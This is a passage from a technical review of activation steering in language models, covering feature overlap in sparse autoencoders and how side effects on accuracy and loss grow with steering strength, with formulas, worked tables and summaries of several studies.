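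The effect was larger for feature pairs with a higher cosine, and it remained after the team controlled for similarity between the descriptions. It was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia. This is the most direct evidence that overlap affects a language model's output even when two features seem unrelated.

However, the experiment does not test the sign or the slope, because for each sentence Gong and colleagues tried strengths from −20 to 20 and recorded the one that moved the output furthest towards the target. Choosing the best strength this way can make almost any direction look somewhat effective, so only the comparisons with random latents and between cosine levels are informative.

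Many of these overlaps are also too large to be due to chance. At one layer of Pythia-70M, about 14 per cent of pairs overlapped by more than 0.1, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for random directions in 512 dimensions. For random directions, an overlap of 0.4, the lower limit of the experiment's highest group, would be nine standard deviations from zero. Training must have placed such latents close together, or the SAE must have split one feature between them.

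Gong and colleagues also looked for overlaps shared by Pythia and GPT-2. Incidental overlaps should differ between the two models, as they did between Olah and colleagues' toy networks. But the team found 459,229 pairs of features that had similar descriptions in both models, an overlap above 0.4, and meanings that seemed largely unrelated. They had two language models check these pairs for a less obvious link, such as a shared theme or cause and effect, and at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7 per cent of them.

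In a second test on 3,800 pairs of features, a language model had to choose which of two pairs was more closely related. The two pairs had equally dissimilar descriptions, but one had a much larger overlap. The model chose the pair with the larger overlap 64 per cent of the time, so some of the supposedly unrelated features are probably related.

Gong and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that superposition in language models is not random. Their results support this for the largest overlaps, but some of the matches between models could be coincidences. A dictionary of 32,768 latents contains 537 million pairs, and a match required only similar descriptions, not latents that respond to the same text.

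## Steering experiments: how side effects grow with strength

A linear readout moves in proportion to the push, while a readout with a threshold responds only when the push is strong enough. Steering at several strengths should therefore help show which kind matters more. In an early theoretical paper, *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) predicted a third pattern, in which the intended effect grows linearly with the length of the steering vector while the model's general helpfulness falls with the square of that length.

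### A quadratic loss from random shifts

Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability that the model gives the correct answer to a question. The model scores each possible answer, and an answer's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. They assume that steering towards an unrelated behaviour shifts the scores of the likely answers at random, up as often as down.

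Raising a wrong answer's score by x adds more weight than lowering another's by x removes, because the average of e^x and e^(−x) is about 1 + x²/2. The shifts are proportional to the strength r, so the total weight of the wrong answers grows with r². This leads to an upper bound on the probability of the correct answer:

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + k²r²/2))

Here P₀ is the probability without steering, k sets how far the scores shift per unit of strength, and c is a number below 1 that loosens the bound. Random overlaps would produce shifts like these, but so would any other cause of random shifts.

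The correct answer's score shifts too. On a single question, its probability rises or falls roughly linearly with steering strength. Averaged across many questions, the linear changes cancel and leave a quadratic change, whose sign depends on how probable the model originally considered the correct answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and steering moves the gap between their scores by 1 in either direction. A correct answer at 90 per cent moves to 96 or 77 per cent, an average loss of 3.6 points. A correct answer at 30 per cent moves to 54 or 14 per cent, an average gain of 3.7 points. Random crosstalk should therefore do the most harm on questions that the model usually gets right.

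The bound alone does not prove that weak steering does harm. In Wolf and colleagues' results, c was at most 0.5, so at zero strength the bound lies above the true helpfulness. With c = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the bound does not fall to P₀ until r reaches 2.8, and helpfulness could stay flat up to that point without violating the theorem.

Their measurements on Llama 2 13B support a quadratic. They added vectors for behaviours such as racism at several layers and tested the model on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge. The probability of the correct answer peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides, roughly as a parabola. The fitted values of k were 0.33 to 0.66, somewhat above the 0.1 to 0.4 they estimated from the shifts in the scores. The intended effect followed an S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and level at the ends. At a strength of 2.5,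 the behaviour had changed substantially, but helpfulness had fallen only moderately.

### Why token probabilities rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, replace the random shifts with a model they can solve. They divide the vocabulary into concepts. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and tokens from that concept are more likely to come next. The network stores a free vector for each context and computes token scores as a linear function of that vector, without normalisation. They assume that training has made the network's predictions perfect. The steering vector is a difference of means.

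In this model, steering with strength α multiplies each token's weight by an exponential:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z in contexts that express the concept, minus its average in other contexts. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Stronger steering raises that average, which eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the highest M. The probability of most tokens therefore rises to a peak and then declines. Off-target tokens have lower M than target tokens, so they peak at a lower strength.

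The next table works through an example with four tokens.

| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, strongest | 2 | 1% | 10% | 36% | 85% |
| Target | 1 | 9% | 32% | 44% | 14% |
| Off-target, unrelated | 0 | 20% | 26% | 13% | 1% |
| Off-target, opposite | −1 | 70% | 33% | 6% | 0% |

The unrelated token's probability peaks at a strength of about 0.8, and the second target token's at about 1.9. Steering would therefore seem to promote the unrelated token if an experimenter compared only α = 0 and α = 1, but to suppress it if they compared only α = 1 and α = 2. The gap between any two tokens' scores changes linearly with α throughout, so a side effect that reverses as steering gets stronger is not evidence of thresholds or error correction.

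The theory also predicts the cross-entropy, the model's average loss when it predicts the next token. Near zero strength it rises by

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the model's unsteered predictions, averaged over contexts. There is no linear term because perfect predictions already minimise the loss, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The argument needs neither random signs nor overlapping features. Any well-trained model should lose performance quadratically under a weak push in almost any direction, so a quadratic loss is poor evidence for crosstalk.

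The quadratic approximation is also accurate only for small α. In the four-token example, it predicts a loss of 0.24 nats at α = 1, but the actual loss is 0.34. As α increases further, the loss approaches a straight line with a slope of 2.6 nats per unit of α.

Real transformers normalise their activations, so the loss eventually levels off as steering gets stronger. The steering vector comes to dominate the normalised activation, and the output approaches a fixed set of probabilities that no longer depends on the prompt.

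Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts such as joy, mathematics and medicine. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was consistently U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off under very strong steering. How often a concept appeared in generated text followed the predicted S-shape in most cases, with more exceptions for difficult concepts such as lying and for steering at early layers.

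Most of the plotted tokens also rose and then fell. The plots show only the eight most likely tokens under very strong steering, nearly all related to the concept, so they give little evidence on whether unrelated tokens peak earlier.

### Collateral damage as a squared distance

The collateral damage of Nguyen and colleagues, the average squared change along non-target feature directions, also grows with the square of the push. If steering moves an activation from h to x, the damage is

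(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ over those directions f.

If the directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, Σ is the identity matrix divided by m, and the damage is

‖x − h‖² / m

For a tight frame, the damage depends only on the length of the shift, as calculated earlier. Uneven directions change the coefficient, but the damage still grows with the square of the steering strength α, because adding αd to an activation always produces a damage of α²(dᵀΣd).

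Accuracy on six benchmarks has a correlation stronger than −0.9 with this damage, which is consistent with a quadratic loss, but other curves would fit almost as well. With evenly spaced strengths and no measurement noise, accuracy that fell in a straight line would have a correlation of −0.97 with the squared strength. If the accuracy loss grew with the fifth power of strength, reaching only 3 per cent of its final value halfway through the range, the correlation would still be −0.93.

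Nguyen and colleagues also compared two ways of rotating an activation towards a target. One takes the shortest path, which is the best choice if all directions matter equally. The other uses Σ, estimated from ordinary activations, to avoid the most damaging directions. Averaged over all strengths and benchmarks, the two methods' accuracies differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in each of four models. Either the arrangement of features matters much less than the length of the shift, or this Σ does not capture the part of the arrangement that matters.

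### Eleven side effects and gains at low strength

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much broader test. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. It tested most steering methods at 14 strengths, with up to 500 target concepts.

Their eleven measures of side effects cover fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias and two kinds of safety behaviour. They divide the loss on each measure by the width of its scale, then average the eleven results.

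For methods with adjustable strength, the combined side effects generally grew with the intended effect. One of the strongest methods, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised the concept score (on a scale from 0 to 2) by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one. The eleven measures worsened by an average of 11 and 12 per cent of their ranges, respectively. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a written instruction without also causing more side effects.

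Simple steering vectors did worse. On English prompts in the smaller model, a difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 but lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. A control vector made from randomly divided examples changed each of the three scores by at most 0.012. The control's smaller effect may be due to its length rather than its direction, because the difference between the means of two random groups is usually a much shorter vector unless the experimenter rescales it.

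Some methods improved other abilities at low strength. In the smaller model, weak steering with some methods raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A purely quadratic loss cannot produce this pattern, but a loss with a linear part can:

change in accuracy = bα − cα²

If b is 4 points and c is 8 points, accuracy peaks half a point above its starting value at α = 0.25 and falls below that value once α exceeds 0.5. The linear part changes sign if we reverse the steering direction, as crosstalk on active features should.

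Random overlap is still an unlikely cause. It would make b positive for some concepts and negative for others, and averaging over 500 concepts would shrink its effect by a factor of about 22. A gain that remains after averaging probably comes from something the vectors share. Yang and colleagues interpret it as an interaction between the injected concept and the tested ability. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues doesn't rule out such gains, because it concerns the average loss on text like the training data rather than scores on one exam.

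Steering in both directions can also reveal damage that occurs whichever way the model is pushed. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, a judge model rated how much four models hallucinated on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average from 1.86 to about 2.08. The sycophancy score, by contrast, fell from 2.29 to 1.35 in one direction and rose to 2.77 in the other.

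### Removing one feature or direction

In the running example, ablating an active feature shifts the other linear readouts one fifth as far as steering at a relative norm of 50 per cent does. If the loss is quadratic, crosstalk from the ablation should increase the loss only one twenty-fifth as much.

The measured effects of ablation are mostly small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much the loss rises when each of the 50 most influential SAE latents is removed, one at a time, in nine language models. The average increase ranged from 0.016 nats in Gemma-2-2B to 0.11 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B, which raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 2 to 12 per cent. These figures overstate the crosstalk from a typical ablation, because they cover only the most influential latents and include the effect of losing the information each latent carried.

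Effects on unrelated tasks give a cleaner comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine latents selected for a task cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Removing nine random latents that were about as active reduced it to 93.6 per cent on average, a loss of about 0.7 points per latent. Some of that loss may have come from random latents that were needed for the task.

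Ablating a whole direction can also leave most behaviour intact. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a single direction at all 80 layers of a model. The number of answers that derailed, the behaviour associated with that direction, fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction preserved the behaviour but changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in one test and 44 in the other. A random direction typically contains only 1 or 2 per cent of an activation's length, so even small disturbances can alter the exact wording of a long answer, which makes wording a poor measure of meaningful side effects.

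*From Directions to Cones* (2025) also reports little average change on 200 unrelated prompts after researchers removed directions associated with truth. But they had already excluded directions that changed the output too much, which partly guaranteed a small average.

A weak effect from ablating a latent does not show that its direction has little overlap with others, because several latents may carry the same information and make up for the missing one. In a preliminary check described in *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing one latent rarely changed even the behaviour associated with it. The same seems to happen outside language models. In an image classifier studied in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of the selected latents changed none of the predicted classes. Amplification does not have this problem, because it adds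 to the signal whether or not other latents carry it too.

Redundancy makes ablation look mild for a reason unrelated to the length of the change. Steering can also be mild. *How Far Can You Steer?* selected interventions that limited losses on three benchmarks to about 3 percentage points. These raised perplexity by 6.6 per cent on average, which is within the range for the most influential latents. Testing the predicted factor of five would require amplifying and ablating the same directions by known lengths and measuring the same side effects.

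### Straight line, quadratic or threshold?

The steering strengths in these studies are hard to compare. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured average activation lengths of 9.4 at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 403 at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, so a vector of length 10 would have a relative norm of 106 per cent in the first model and 2.5 per cent in the second. Wolf, Taimeskhanov, Yang and their colleagues all report strengths as coefficients on their own vectors, so their curves do not show the relative norm at which the damage begins.

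*How Far Can You Steer?* uses relative norms to measure steering strength. Across 56 interventions, those with larger relative norms tended to cause a larger loss on ordinary text (a rank correlation of 0.82) and, less consistently, a larger fall in accuracy on maths problems (0.57). These rank correlations show that damage tends to grow with strength, but they don't show the shape of the curve.

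Benchmark noise also hides the shape of the side-effect curve at low strengths. For example, three models could each lose 20 points of accuracy at a relative norm of 100 per cent but follow different curves up to that point.

| Relative norm | Straight line | Quadratic | Fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
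| 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

If steering switches 5 per cent of 1,500 answers between correct and incorrect, the standard error of the loss is about 0.6 points. An experimenter could then tell a linear loss from a quadratic one at a relative norm of 10 per cent, but would need a norm of about 30 per cent to tell a quadratic loss from a fifth-power one, because below that the quadratic loss looks flat.

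Side effects also depend on how many tokens are steered. When Bhandari and Wade steered all tokens, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36, but when they steered only the last token, it stayed flat at every strength. MMLU requires only one prediction per question, so last-token steering was applied only once per question, which makes the flat curve weak evidence of a threshold.

The clearest abrupt change in these experiments was in an intended effect, the length of the models' reasoning. Steering four models towards longer reasoning lengthened it gradually, until the answers ran on without stopping. Steering towards shorter reasoning cut its length by only 12 to 30 per cent before the models suddenly failed to produce usable answers. This looks more like text generation breaking down than unrelated features crossing their thresholds one by one.

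The curve may also depend on the layer where the push is added. Khan and colleagues found that steering Gemma-2 2B with SAE latents broke down at layer 24, close to the output. They attribute this to the push being about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22, but they scaled their pushes to the length of the activation, so the relative norm should have been similar at both layers. Steering may also have broken down because fewer layers remained to suppress the disturbance, which would fit the finding that activation plateaus sharpen from layer to layer.

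The evidence suggests that individual side effects change linearly with steering strength when strength is low. Ong and colleagues' behaviour scores changed almost linearly up to relative norms of about 1 to 10 per cent in the Gemma models and 30 to 80 per cent in Qwen. The MMLU gains that disappear when the push is reversed also suggest a linear component. Neither result shows a flat region without side effects. Crosstalk on active features should produce this pattern, but so would related meanings and shared components in the vectors.

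The evidence best supports a quadratic relationship between average performance and steering strength near zero. Losses are U-shaped in eleven models, and the curves in Llama 2 are parabolas. The relationship cannot stay quadratic under strong steering, because the loss eventually levels off, but the relative norm at which it stops being quadratic is unknown.

The evidence for the flat-then-steep curve comes mainly from experiments that perturb activations directly. In GPT-2, for example, rotating activations had little effect until about 40°, which corresponds to a relative norm of 84 per cent. With normalisation, the idealised dose-response calculation predicts that doubling the relative norm from 25 to 50 per cent multiplies the number of additional lost features by about eight, and doubling it again to 100 per cent multiplies it by about six. A quadratic curve would multiply the loss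 by four each time. Steering studies so far have not measured side effects precisely enough at known relative norms to distinguish between the two curves.
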